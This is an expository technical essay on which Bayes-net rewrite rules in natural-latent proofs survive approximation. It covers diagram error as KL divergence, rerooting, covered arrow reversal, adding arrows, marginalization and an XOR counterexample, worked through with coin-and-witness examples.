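# Which Bayes-net rewrite rules in natural-latent proofs still hold approximately

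## Diagrams, their errors and natural latents

A natural latent is a hidden variable that accounts for everything two observed quantities have in common and can be worked out from either one alone. The usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant chunks of the gas each give a good estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact state of one chunk doesn't help predict the other any further.

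Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the idea to study translation between two agents, such as scientists with rival theories or a human and an AI. The agents make the same predictions about the same observations, but their models contain different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that her latent is a function of the other's. She can be sure if her latent is natural, and without further assumptions, no other kind of latent guarantees this.

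The proofs of such results consist mostly of diagrams. A proof starts from a few Bayes nets that fit the probability distribution, then drops variables, reverses arrows and merges diagrams until it reaches the diagram that expresses the theorem. If the rules are right and the starting diagrams fit exactly, the final diagram does too. In practice the starting diagrams fit only approximately, so anyone who wants to use the theorem has to know how each step affects a small error. Some steps leave the error unchanged, some increase it slightly, and some can turn a tiny error into a large one.

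### One coin, two witnesses

Someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen. Two witnesses see the result and report it, but each is wrong one time in ten, independently of the other. The two reports, X1 and X2, are the observed variables. The coin's result, Λ, is a latent, meaning a variable that someone adds to the observed ones to explain or summarise them.

A Bayes net is a graph with one node per variable and arrows between the nodes, with no path of arrows that leads back to its own start. The nodes that send an arrow into a variable are its parents. The graph stands for a formula in which the joint probability is a product of one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents. For the witnesses the obvious graph is X1 ← Λ → X2, which stands for

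P(Λ, X1, X2) = P(Λ) · P(X1|Λ) · P(X2|Λ).

This formula constrains the distribution only because the diagram has no arrow from X1 to X2. Every distribution factors as P(Λ) · P(X1|Λ) · P(X2|Λ, X1) by the chain rule. Leaving out the arrow removes X1 from the last factor, which is correct only if the first report doesn't help predict the second once the coin is known. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* states more generally that absent arcs represent assumptions of conditional independence.

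Textbooks mostly use such graphs to define a distribution. In proofs about natural latents, by contrast, the distribution P comes first, and a diagram is a property that P has or lacks. An arrow therefore allows a dependence but does not require one. As Wentworth and Lorell point out, three fully independent variables satisfy every diagram over those variables, however many superfluous arrows it has. The arrows also need not follow cause and effect, since a factorization can be correct in an order that no physical process follows.

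Three quantities from information theory measure how far a distribution is from having such a property. All logarithms are base 2, so the quantities are in bits.

Entropy, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), is the average number of bits needed to specify X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average number of bits someone who knows Y still needs to specify X. Given one witness's report, the coin's entropy is H(Λ|X1) = 0.469 bits, the same as that of a variable with two outcomes whose probabilities are 10% and 90%.

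Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X once Z is known. It is symmetric in X and Y, never negative, and zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. The two reports share I(X1;X2) = 0.320 bits, but they are independent given the coin, so I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose someone models the two reports as independent fair coins. That model gives each of the four possible pairs of reports probability 0.25. The true probabilities are 0.41 for each of the two pairs that agree and 0.09 for each of the two that disagree. The divergence is

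0.82 · log(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 · log(0.09/0.25) = 0.585 − 0.265 = 0.320 bits.

This is the same number as the mutual information of the reports, and the agreement is no accident.

### The error of a diagram

Given a distribution P and a diagram G, let P_G be the product of P's conditional probabilities along G, with one factor for each variable given its parents. The error of G is KL(P ‖ P_G), and P satisfies G "to within ε" if this error is at most ε. In the example just computed, G was the diagram with two nodes and no arrow, P_G was the product of the two separate report probabilities, and the error was 0.320 bits. Of all distributions Q that factor along G, P_G gives the smallest KL(P ‖ Q).

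Written as a single divergence, the error is hard to work with. It becomes easy once it splits into one piece per variable. List the variables as V1, …, Vn in an order that respects the arrows, so that parents always come before their children. The chain rule writes P as the product of the factors P(Vi | V1, …, Vi−1), while P_G is the product of the factors P(Vi | parents of Vi). The logarithm of P/P_G is then a sum, with one term for each variable:

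log [ P(Vi | all earlier variables) / P(Vi | parents of Vi) ].

Average each term over P. The result is H(Vi | parents) − H(Vi | all earlier variables). The parents are among the earlier variables, so this difference is exactly the conditional mutual information between Vi and the earlier variables that are not its parents. Hence

error of G = Σ I(Vi ; earlier non-parents of Vi | parents of Vi).

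Each variable contributes to the diagram's error the information that its missing incoming arrows would have carried, so a variable with arrows from every earlier variable contributes nothing.

The individual terms depend on the chosen order, but their total does not. Take the diagram over Λ, X1 and X2 with no arrows. In the order Λ, X1, X2, the coin contributes 0, the first report contributes its 0.531 bits of information about the coin, and the second report contributes another 0.531. In the order X1, X2, Λ, the contributions are 0, 0.320 and 0.742. Both add up to 1.062 bits, because the sum equals Σ H(Vi | parents) − H(V1, …, Vn), which does not depend on the order. In a proof, a bound on one variable's share of the error is guaranteed only for the order used to compute it.

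The same list of independence statements, in which each variable is independent of its earlier non-parents given its parents, is known in the graphical models literature as the recursive basis of the graph. *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2023) proves that any independence that follows from this list has an error no larger than the list's total error. That total equals the diagram error, by the identity above.

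### Mediation and redundancy

The table below shows the two halves of the definition of a natural latent as diagrams, for two observed variables. The last column gives the errors for the coin and its witnesses.

| Condition | Diagrams | Errors | Coin and witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | X1 ← Λ → X2 | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | 0 |
| Weak redundancy | X2 → X1 → Λ and X1 → X2 → Λ | I(Λ;X2\|X1) and I(Λ;X1\|X2) | 0.211 bits each |
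| Strong redundancy | Λ ← X1 → Λ and Λ ← X2 → Λ | H(Λ\|X1) and H(Λ\|X2) | 0.469 bits each |

Mediation means the observed variables are independent given the latent. In the order Λ, X1, X2, the only missing arrow is the one from X1 to X2, so the sum has one term.

Weak redundancy means that, given either observed variable, the other adds no information about the latent. In the chain X2 → X1 → Λ, the only missing arrow is the one from X2 to Λ. The coin satisfies this condition poorly, because a second witness adds 0.211 bits of information about it for someone who has heard only the first.

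Strong redundancy means that each observed variable by itself determines the latent. Λ appears twice in its diagram, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) explains the two copies as variables that always have the same value. If X1 screens off one copy from the other, then no uncertainty about Λ remains once X1 is known. The diagram's error is I(Λ;Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X1). The best guess of Λ from X1 is wrong with probability at most half this conditional entropy in bits, so an error of 0.02 bits means at most one wrong guess in a hundred.

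Strong redundancy implies weak redundancy with no larger an error, because

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2).

For the coin, this gives 0.469 = 0.211 + 0.258. The last term is the uncertainty that remains after both witnesses report, most of it from cases where they disagree. The converse does not hold for a given latent. If we add the result of an unrelated coin toss to Λ, the mediation and weak redundancy errors do not change, but each strong redundancy error rises by one bit because neither report contains information about the extra toss.

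A natural latent satisfies mediation and redundancy, but published definitions differ over which kind of redundancy they require. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) required the weak kind, under the name "insensitivity". Wentworth and Lorell require the strong kind, H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every observed variable Xi. Intervening work uses "stochastic natural latent" for a latent with weak redundancy and "deterministic natural latent" for one with strong redundancy. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) illustrates the difference with a coin whose label gives its exact bias. Someone tosses the coin in two batches and counts the heads in each. The full label is approximately a stochastic natural latent, because the two batches give about equally good estimates of it. It is not a deterministic one, because neither batch determines the last digits. The label's first binary digit, which is roughly whether the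 bias is above or below one half, is close to being a deterministic natural latent.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) also uses the terms weak and strong redundancy, but for a different distinction. It calls redundancy weak if all the observed variables but one give about as much information on the latent as the whole set does, and strong if any single one of them does. The two are the same with two observed variables, but the difference is large with many. The post's test case is a quantity θ with a standard normal distribution and 24 measurements of it, each with independent noise that has half θ's standard deviation. Mediation holds exactly. All but one of the measurements lack only 0.030 bits of the full set's information about θ, while one measurement alone lacks 2.139 bits. Both figures are conditional mutual informations, so both are weak in the sense of the table.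 If the measurements are grouped into two halves of twelve and each half is treated as one observed variable, either half lacks about 0.49 bits. The post recommends the same grouping for a long series of die rolls.

### Why the conditions hold only approximately

Exact natural latents exist only for a very particular kind of distribution. With strong redundancy, Λ must equal some function of X1 and some function of X2, so the two functions must agree with probability one. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as a deterministic constraint between the observed variables, which must be independent given that constraint. Any pair of values that violates the constraint must have probability zero.

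Weak redundancy has the same problem. If every pair of values (x1, x2) has positive probability, however small, exact weak redundancy requires P(λ|x1) = P(λ|x1,x2) = P(λ|x2) for every pair. Since P(λ|x1) does not depend on x2, P(λ|x2) must be the same for every x2. The same argument works for x1, so Λ is independent of X1 and X2 jointly. Mediation then forces X1 and X2 to be independent of each other. *Natural Latents: The Math* also concludes that if no probability is zero, only independent variables have an exact natural latent, and that this latent can be a constant.

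Real measurements are noisy, and noise gives nearly every outcome a little probability. If each witness errs only one time in a thousand, the weak redundancy errors drop to 0.0094 bits and the strong ones to 0.0114 bits, but they reach zero only if the witnesses never err. More data also shrinks the errors without eliminating them. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, takes the median result (heads or tails, whichever came up more), and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Given the second batch, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the first batch's median. Nearly all of that comes from coins with a bias close to one half, where the two batches may well have different medians.

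So a theorem that holds only at ε = 0 would be a theorem about almost nothing that anyone wants to apply it to.

### The rules and where they come from

The rewrite rules come from Wentworth and Lorell's *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (2023), a post they wrote as groundwork for their first proofs about natural latents. It lists the Re-Rooting Rule for Markov Chains, the Joint Independence Rule, the Frankenstein Rule, the Factorization Transfer Rule, the Stitching Rule for a Shared Markov Blanket, and some smaller Bookkeeping Rules.

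Diagrams are used partly because they are easy to read. One diagram combines several independence statements that would each take a line of algebra. The larger attraction is that they are supposed to make errors easy to track. A proof's author writes an ε under each starting diagram, applies the approximate version of each rule, and reads off a bound under the last diagram. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gets its bounds from the same split into one term per variable that gives the sum identity above. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* proves the central theorem of the 2025 paper again, using entropies and mutual informations instead of diagrams. It describes this version as shorter in the algebra, but credits the diagrams with machinery for working directly with causal structures. The sum identity translates between the two styles and is usually the quickest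 way to check a suspicious diagram step.

A correction to the post withdraws one of the bookkeeping rules as first stated. The list of rules is also not known to be complete. A reviewer asked under the post whether anyone could classify all such rules, and one person replied that there is probably no full classification. A proof may well contain a step that none of the named rules covers, in which case its author has to bound the error directly.

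### What it takes for a rule to survive

"The rule still holds approximately" can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in what they are worth. A rule that is valid for exact diagrams can fare in one of four ways when the diagrams have errors:

- The error does not grow. The new diagram's error is at most that of the diagram it came from.
- The error grows at most linearly. It is at most C times the sum of the premises' errors, where the constant C may depend on the number of variables but not on the distribution. Rules that simply add up the errors of two diagrams belong here.
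- There is a uniform bound, but a worse one, such as √ε. A uniform bound goes to zero with the premises' errors and is the same for every distribution, however many values the variables can take.
- There is no uniform bound. Some distributions then have premise errors as small as anyone likes, while the error of the conclusion stays above a fixed amount.

Database theorists have studied the gap between the first two outcomes and the rest under the name approximate implication. They ask whether a constraint that follows from others still nearly holds in a database where the others only nearly hold. *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (2018) defines a λ-approximate implication as one where the error of the conclusion is at most λ times the total error of the premises. Errors there are conditional mutual informations, as they are here. For example, if A is independent of B, and A is independent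 of C given B, then A is independent of C. The approximate version, I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B) + I(A;C|B), holds for every distribution, so λ = 1. Setting the premises' errors to zero in an approximate implication always yields the exact one.

A correct proof that a rule holds exactly is not, by itself, evidence that its approximate version has a linear error bound. *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* (2023) credits Kaced and Romashchenko with the first examples of "essentially conditional" inequalities. These hold when their premises hold exactly, but no finite constants bound their error by a linear combination of the violations of those premises.

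The fact that a rule holds exactly is some, weaker evidence that it also holds approximately. Diagram error is a continuous function of the probabilities, and for variables with a fixed, finite number of values, the set of all distributions is closed and bounded. If an exact rule holds on that whole set, small errors in the premises guarantee a small error in the conclusion, although the bound may be very loose and may get worse as the variables take more values. So when a rule has no uniform bound, either the exact rule relied on a side condition, such as every probability being positive, that distributions can satisfy while coming arbitrarily close to violating it, or the bound grows without limit as the number of values increases.

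The differences grow quickly in a proof with many steps. A series of linear steps gives a linear bound, so a factor of 3 followed by a factor of 2 turns an error of 0.0001 bits into at most 0.0006. Two square-root steps in a row turn the same 0.0001 into 0.01 and then 0.1, which is hardly an approximation for a latent of one or two bits. After a single step with no uniform bound, the ε's on the starting diagrams no longer limit the final error, unless an added premise rules out the distributions that cause large errors.

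## Rewriting a single diagram: rerooting and adding arrows

Many steps in a diagram proof turn one diagram into another over the same variables by reversing an arrow, adding one, or moving the root of a chain. Such a step never increases the error if every distribution that fits the old diagram exactly also fits the new one exactly. Otherwise, the new diagram's error can be arbitrarily large even when the old one's is zero.

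### Factorization transfer

The proof needs a lemma about a second distribution, Q. Suppose Q factors exactly along a diagram G and is a good approximation to P. Then P approximately satisfies G, with an error no larger than the divergence between the two distributions:

KL(P ‖ P_G) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q).

To see why, write log(P/Q) as log(P/P_G) + log(P_G/Q) and average both parts over P. The first average is the error of G. In the second, P_G and Q are both products along G, so the logarithm splits into one term per variable, log [P(Vi | parents) / Q(Vi | parents)]. For any fixed values of the parents, the average of this term over Vi is itself a KL divergence, between P's conditional distribution and Q's. Hence

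KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(P ‖ P_G) + Σ E[ KL( P(Vi | parents) ‖ Q(Vi | parents) ) ],

where E is the average over the parents' values under P. The terms in the sum are never negative, so dropping them gives the inequality. They all vanish when Q = P_G, which is why no other distribution that fits G comes closer to P. *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2023) derives the same identity and calls P_G the Markov projection of P onto G. Wentworth and Lorell start from KL(P ‖ Q), split it with the chain rule and subtract the extra terms.

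The two witnesses from the coin example illustrate the extra terms. Suppose someone models their reports as independent, with a 60% chance of heads for each. The divergence from the true distribution to this model is 0.379 bits. Of this, 0.320 bits is the error of the diagram with no arrow, because the reports are dependent. The other 0.059 bits comes from the wrong percentages, at about 0.029 bits per witness. The full 0.379 bits is therefore a valid but slightly loose upper bound on the diagram's error.

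The order of P and Q in the divergence matters. Suppose that under P, X and Y are both 0 with probability 99%, and otherwise share a value drawn uniformly from 2^1000 others. Let Q put all its probability on X = Y = 0. Q fits the diagram with no arrow between X and Y, and the reversed divergence KL(Q ‖ P) is only −log 0.99 = 0.0145 bits. But P's error on that diagram is I(X;Y), which equals H(X) = 10.08 bits because X determines Y. So a proof that bounds only KL(Q ‖ P) can't use the transfer rule.

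### Why a valid one-premise step is free

Let G and G' be diagrams over the same variables, and suppose every distribution that fits G exactly also fits G' exactly. Then, for any distribution P, the error of G' is at most the error of G.

The proof takes Q = P_G. This Q fits G exactly, so by assumption it also fits G'. The transfer rule for G' then gives

KL(P ‖ P_G') ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(P ‖ P_G).

Wentworth and Lorell call this the Bookkeeping Rule. They added it to *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* in October 2024 to replace the paper's separate bookkeeping rules, each of which had needed its own proof. Taking any number of these steps in a row also adds no error, so the bound after fifty of them is still the original ε.

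If the assumption fails, some distribution fits G exactly but has a positive error for G'. If we take k independent draws from that distribution and let each variable stand for its list of k values, the error of G stays zero while the error of G' is multiplied by k. Because k can be arbitrarily large, no function of G's error can bound the error of G'. Linear bounds with a constant above 1 and square-root bounds therefore occur only for rules with at least two premises.

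With two premises, the proof fails at its first line, which needs a Q that satisfies both diagrams. The projection of P onto the first diagram satisfies that diagram exactly but may violate the second.

When a diagram repeats a variable, as in Λ ← X1 → Λ, the two copies of Λ are independent given X1 under P_G, so they can differ. The one-premise result applies to such a diagram only if the rewrite would still be valid with two different variables in place of the copies. A step that relies on the copies being equal needs its own bound.

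### Rerooting a chain

A Markov chain is a diagram in which the variables form a line and each one depends only on its neighbour. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the example of a widget on an assembly line, where X1 is its state after the first stage, X2 its state after the second, and so on. With four stages, X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 stands for the product

P(X1) · P(X2|X1) · P(X3|X2) · P(X4|X3).

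X1 is the root, the variable without a parent. To move the root to X2, replace P(X1) · P(X2|X1) with P(X2) · P(X1|X2). Both equal P(X1,X2), so the product as a whole doesn't change. The same exchange between X2 and X3 moves the root again and gives X1 ← X2 ← X3 → X4. Wherever the denominator is positive, every version equals

P(X1,X2) · P(X2,X3) · P(X3,X4) / [P(X2) · P(X3)],

a formula in which no variable is special as the root.

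These equalities hold for every P, including one that doesn't satisfy the chain. Suppose power cuts raise the fault rate at every stage on some days. Then early faults help predict late ones even when the state in between is known, so the chain fits only approximately. Each choice of root still gives the same P_G, and therefore the same error. Rooting the chain at the third stage means inferring the earlier states backwards from it and the later one forwards, even though faults only move forward in time.

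With three variables, only the choice of middle variable matters. Mediation, X1 ← Λ → X2, is the same condition as X1 → Λ → X2. The weak redundancy diagram X2 → X1 → Λ is the same as X2 ← X1 → Λ. Rerooting can't turn mediation into redundancy, because that would put a different variable in the middle.

Rerooting does change which variable's term contains the error. For the coin and its witnesses, all 0.211 bits are in Λ's term when the diagram is X2 → X1 → Λ, and in X2's term when it is Λ → X1 → X2. If a proof uses a separate bound for each variable, those bounds have to be recomputed after rerooting.

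The rule extends to trees, where every node except the root has one parent. Moving the root to one of its children flips one arrow and exchanges the same two factors as before. Mediation with many observed variables is such a tree, with Λ at the centre, so it can also be drawn as X1 → Λ with arrows from Λ to X2, …, Xn.

### Reversing a covered arrow

Rerooting works because the two variables at the ends of the arrow have no other parents. It is enough for them to have the same other parents. Suppose the arrow runs from X to Y, and every other parent of either variable is a parent of both. Call these shared parents Z. The two factors for X and Y are then

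P(X|Z) · P(Y|X,Z) = P(X,Y|Z) = P(Y|Z) · P(X|Y,Z).

The right-hand side is the diagram's factorization after the arrow is reversed. No other factor changes, so P_G and the error stay the same.

*A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (Chickering, 2013; first published in 1995) calls such an arrow covered. Reversing it can't create a cycle. A cycle would need a second directed path from X to Y, and the last node before Y on that path would be a parent of Y and therefore also of X. The original diagram would then already contain a cycle.

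Chickering proves that reversing a single arrow gives an equivalent diagram, one that fits the same distributions, only if the arrow is covered. He also proves that reversing covered arrows one at a time can turn any diagram into any equivalent one, and that the number of reversals needed is the number of arrows that point in opposite directions in the two diagrams. Each such reversal leaves the product unchanged, so equivalent diagrams have equal errors for every P.

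One can check equivalence by eye with an older test by Verma and Pearl, which Chickering also uses. Two diagrams are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows into one node from two nodes that have no arrow between them. Complete diagrams, which have an arrow between every pair of variables, therefore have no v-structures, so any two over the same variables are equivalent even if their arrows point in different directions.

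### Adding an arrow

Any new arrow is allowed as long as it doesn't create a cycle, and it never increases the error. The sum identity shows by how much the error falls. An arrow from V to W changes only the term for W, and it reduces the error by

I(W ; V | old parents of W).

For the coin and its witnesses, the diagram with no arrows has an error of 1.062 bits. Adding Λ → X1 removes 0.531 bits, and adding Λ → X2 removes the other 0.531. The reduction from adding an arrow depends on which arrows are already there. If X2 already has an arrow from X1, adding Λ → X2 removes only 0.211 bits, because X1 already provides some of the same information about X2.

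Every distribution that fits a diagram still fits it after an arrow is added. The two diagrams aren't equivalent, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, because the new one fits more distributions. But a proof only requires that the old diagram imply the new one. Deleting an arrow raises the error by the same conditional mutual information that adding it would remove, so the proof needs another premise that bounds this quantity.

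Adding an arrow makes a diagram less informative. A complete diagram has zero error for every distribution because it imposes no constraints. A proof that adds arrows freely can end with a small error bound on a diagram that no longer expresses the theorem.

Merging two nodes is a variant of the same rule. The new node for the pair (X, Y) takes over all the arrows into and out of both. To see why this works, add arrows until X and Y have the same outside parents, an arrow connects them, and every child of one is a child of the other. Treating them as one variable then changes only the notation. The error does not increase, provided that the merger creates no cycle.

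### Reversing an arrow when the parents differ

Most arrows in a larger diagram aren't covered. *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (Shachter 2013), a paper from the 1980s, gives the general procedure for reversing an arrow from X to Y. It requires that no other directed path lead from X to Y. Each variable first inherits the other's parents, and then the arrow between them changes direction. Shachter explains that the extra parents bring both variables to the same state of information before Bayes' theorem is applied.

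The procedure adds arrows, then reverses one covered arrow. Adding arrows can lower the error but not raise it, and the reversal does not change it. The condition about other paths prevents the cycle that would form if a parent of Y that descends from X were made a parent of X.

Take a diagram with the arrows U → A, A → B, C → B and B → D, and suppose a proof needs B → A. A has the parent U, which B lacks, and B has the parent C, which A lacks. So the proof must first add U → B and C → A. The arrow A → B is now covered and can be reversed. In the order U, C, A, B, D, the original error is

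I(C;U) + I(A;C|U) + I(B;U|A,C) + I(D;U,C,A|B).

In the order U, C, B, A, D, the new error is

I(C;U) + I(D;U,C,A|B).

The two terms that disappeared correspond to the two added arrows. The new diagram still implies that U and C are independent, and that D depends on the rest only through B. It no longer implies that A is independent of C given U, or that B is independent of U given A and C. Any later step that uses either fact has to get it from the original diagram. Shachter similarly warns that repeated transformations can lose information from the graph, and advises against manipulating a diagram too much before using it.

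### The XOR counterexample

Skipping the extra parents can introduce a large error. Let A and C be independent fair bits, and let B be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The diagram A → B ← C is missing only the arrow between A and C, so its error is I(A;C) = 0.

Reversing C → B without adding any arrows gives A → B → C, which requires A and C to be independent given B. But A and B together determine C, so the error is I(A;C|B) = 1 bit. Calculating the divergence directly gives the same result. P gives probability 1/4 to each of the four triples (A, B, C) that can occur. Any two of the three bits are independent, so the product P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|B) gives 1/8 to each of the eight triples of bits, and the divergence is log [(1/4)/(1/8)] = 1 bit. If A and C are strings of k random bits and B is their bitwise XOR, the error is k bits, while the original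 diagram still fits exactly.

The reversed arrow was not covered, because A was a parent of B but not of C. The correct procedure adds A → C before reversing the arrow. The result is a complete diagram, which has zero error but implies no conditional independences that a proof could use.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* originally contained the same mistake. It allowed a proof to reorder any complete subgraph, meaning a group of nodes with an arrow between every two of them, as long as no loop appeared. B and C form such a group in the XOR example, so the rule would have permitted the invalid reversal. The error was discovered when a reader used the rule to derive the post's example theorem with one fewer premise, and a counterexample showed that a reordering step was invalid. The corrected post keeps the rule only for a subgraph with no incoming arrows, which is enough for its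 example theorem.

Reordering the nodes in a complete subgraph is also safe if they all have the same outside parents Z, because their factors multiply to the joint probability of the whole group given Z, whatever their order. If the outside parents differ, we can add the missing ones first, unless a directed path leaves the subgraph and comes back into it.

### Checking a rewrite that has no name

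A proof may jump between two diagrams without saying which moves connect them. A standard graphical test called d-separation settles whether the jump is valid. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of its arrows. A node on the path is a collider if both of its neighbouring arrows on the path point into it. Given a set S of known variables, either of two things blocks the path:

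- a node on the path that is not a collider and belongs to S;
- a collider on the path such that neither it nor any of its descendants belongs to S.

S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

A step from G to G' can be checked by listing the variables in an order that respects the arrows of G'. The step is valid, and so adds no error, if each variable's parents in G' d-separate it in G from all the earlier variables that are not its parents. If this fails for any variable, some distribution fits G but not G', and the step has no error bound. The XOR example fails because A → B → C requires B to d-separate A from C in A → B ← C, where B is a collider and conditioning on it opens the path.

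Such a step never needs any moves other than arrow additions and covered reversals. Chickering (2002) proved this result, known as the Meek conjecture, in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*. *Inversion of Bayesian Networks* (2022) states the theorem in terms of distributions: a sequence of these two moves leads from G to G' if and only if every distribution that fits G also fits G'.

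*Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) restates Chickering's limit on the length of the sequence, which is r + 2m moves. Here r is the number of arrows in G' that point the other way in G, and m is the number that connect pairs with no arrow in G. The five-variable example has r = 1 and m = 2, so the limit is five moves, although three were enough. *On characterizing Inclusion of Bayesian Networks* (2013), which predates the proof of the conjecture, shows that a fixed plan of reversals, then additions, then more reversals fails for some pairs of diagrams. Someone who can't find a sequence in that form should therefore run the d-separation test before rejecting the step.

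## Marginalizing variables out of a diagram

Proofs often need to remove a variable, such as a latent that served only as an intermediate step. Marginalizing a variable U means summing over its values, so P(v) = Σ P(u,v), where v stands for the values of all the other variables. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* has no named rule for this, and a reader asked for one in the comments. Wentworth and Lorell still rely on marginalizing in their stitching rule, which starts from diagrams that each cover only some of the variables and so describe a marginal distribution. Marginalizing never increases the error, as long as the smaller diagram has enough arrows.

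### The rule and its proof

Suppose P satisfies a diagram G to within ε. The procedure for removing U is:

1. Sum U out of both P and P_G. Call the results P' and Q.
2. Find a diagram G' over the remaining variables that Q fits exactly.
3. Conclude that P' satisfies G' to within ε.

The proof needs two inequalities:

KL(P' ‖ P'_G') ≤ KL(P' ‖ Q) ≤ KL(P ‖ P_G) ≤ ε.

The left inequality is factorization transfer, applied to P' and Q. The middle one is the data-processing inequality, under which grouping outcomes can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. Lecture notes from the University of Houston (2014) prove it for any grouping. Here each group consists of the outcomes that differ only in the value of U.

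The chain rule for KL divergence, which lecture notes from IISc, the Indian Institute of Science, also prove, gives the exact size of the drop. If V stands for all the remaining variables together, then

KL(P ‖ P_G) = KL(P' ‖ Q) + E[ KL( P(U|V) ‖ P_G(U|V) ) ].

The last term is an average of divergences, so it is never negative. For the coin and its two witnesses, the diagram with no arrows has an error of 1.062 bits. Summing out the coin leaves two reports with no arrow between them and an error of 0.320 bits. The difference of 0.742 bits is the information that the two reports together carry about the coin, which would be zero if the original diagram held exactly.

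For step 2, it is enough that every distribution that fits G exactly has a marginal that fits G'. We can check this with the d-separation test, as for diagrams over the same variables, except that paths in G may run through U.

*Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* proves that a diagram's total error bounds the error of each single independence. The proof uses a different technique, so it is an independent check on the marginalization rule. The paper also includes a family of cases where the two errors are equal, so no constant below 1 would work. For a whole diagram, the marginalization rule gives a tighter bound. If G' makes three independence statements, bounding each separately by ε gives a total of 3ε, while marginalizing gives ε for all three together.

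### Which arrows to add

A variable without children, which Shachter calls barren, is the easiest to remove. Its factor P(W | parents) sums to 1 over the values of W, and no other factor contains W, so summing out W leaves the rest of the product unchanged. G' is G without W and its incoming arrows, and the error falls by exactly W's term in the sum identity, with W last in the order. Evans (2014), in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, states that one can drop any set of variables if the ones that remain include all their own ancestors. So if Λ mediates between twenty observed variables to within ε, it also mediates between any five of them to within ε.

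Now take the middle of a chain, such as the widget's state after the second of four stages. Summing X2 out of P(X1) · P(X2|X1) · P(X3|X2) · P(X4|X3) combines the two factors that contain it into

R(x3|x1) = Σ P(x2|x1) · P(x3|x2), summed over x2.

This sums to 1 over x3, so it is a conditional distribution of X3 given X1, and Q fits X1 → X3 → X4. If the chain holds only approximately, R may differ from P(X3|X1). On the days with power cuts, for instance, X1 predicts X3 better than it would under R. By factorization transfer, replacing R with P(X3|X1) cannot increase the error. The sum identity confirms this, since the new error is I(X4;X1|X3), which is at most I(X4;X1,X2|X3), a term in the old error.

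The same method works for any variable with a single child. Evans's reduction adds arrows from the variable's parents to that child and then deletes the variable.

Those arrows are easy to forget in redundancy diagrams. In the earlier example of a quantity θ with 24 noisy measurements, any 23 of them lack only 0.030 bits of the full set's information about θ, so the diagram X1 → (X2, …, X24) → θ has an error of 0.030 bits. Deleting all the measurements except X1 and X2 requires adding an arrow from X1 to θ, because the deleted measurements were part of the middle node. The resulting diagram imposes no constraint. Without the added arrow, the diagram would be X1 → X2 → θ, which has an error of I(θ;X1|X2) = 0.424 bits, fourteen times the original.

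A common cause is worse, because removing it forces an arrow between its children. Summing Λ out of the mediation diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 gives

Q(x1,x2) = Σ P(λ) · P(x1|λ) · P(x2|λ), summed over λ,

and in general this isn't a product of one factor for x1 and one for x2. The smaller diagram must be X1 → X2, which every distribution satisfies. For the coin, leaving out the arrow would turn an error of zero into one of 0.320 bits. So a proof has to use mediation before it drops the latent.

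The same problem arises when a proof coarsens a latent, replacing Λ with some f(Λ), such as a temperature rounded to the nearest degree. Since f(Λ) depends only on Λ, we can add it to any diagram as a child of Λ without adding error, and then remove Λ. The weak redundancy chain X2 → X1 → Λ → f(Λ) becomes X2 → X1 → f(Λ), with no larger error. In the mediation diagram, however, Λ is a common cause of X1, X2 and f(Λ), so removing it requires arrows between all three, and f(Λ) may no longer mediate between X1 and X2.

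For a variable U with several children in a larger diagram, the arrow-reversal procedure finds a sufficient set of arrows. It reverses the arrows from U to its children one at a time, adding the inherited parents at each step, until U has no children and can be removed. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) describes the net effect as equivalent to marginalizing U. The order of the reversals matters because some orders create a cycle. In an example from *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012), the unwanted variable has arrows to Y5 and Y6, and Y5 has an arrow to Y6, so reversing the arrow to Y6 first would create a cycle. Starting with the child that comes earliest in an order that respects the arrows is always safe.

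### Independences that no single diagram keeps

Sometimes every valid choice of G' loses something that was true of the remaining variables. Richardson and Spirtes (2002), in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models*, give the standard example, a patient who goes through two experiments in a row. The diagram is

A → X ← U → Y ← B,

where A and B are the two randomized treatments, X and Y are their outcomes, and U is the patient's underlying health. It implies that A is independent of Y and B together, and that B is independent of A and X together. Neither statement mentions U, so both remain true after we drop it.

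No Bayes net on A, X, Y and B represents exactly these two facts. Such a net would need arrows between A and X, X and Y, and Y and B, because those pairs can be dependent whatever else we know, and it could have no other arrows. Since A is independent of Y when nothing else is known, X must be a collider, so the arrow between X and Y points into X. By the same reasoning for X and B, Y must be a collider, so the same arrow would also have to point into Y, which is impossible.

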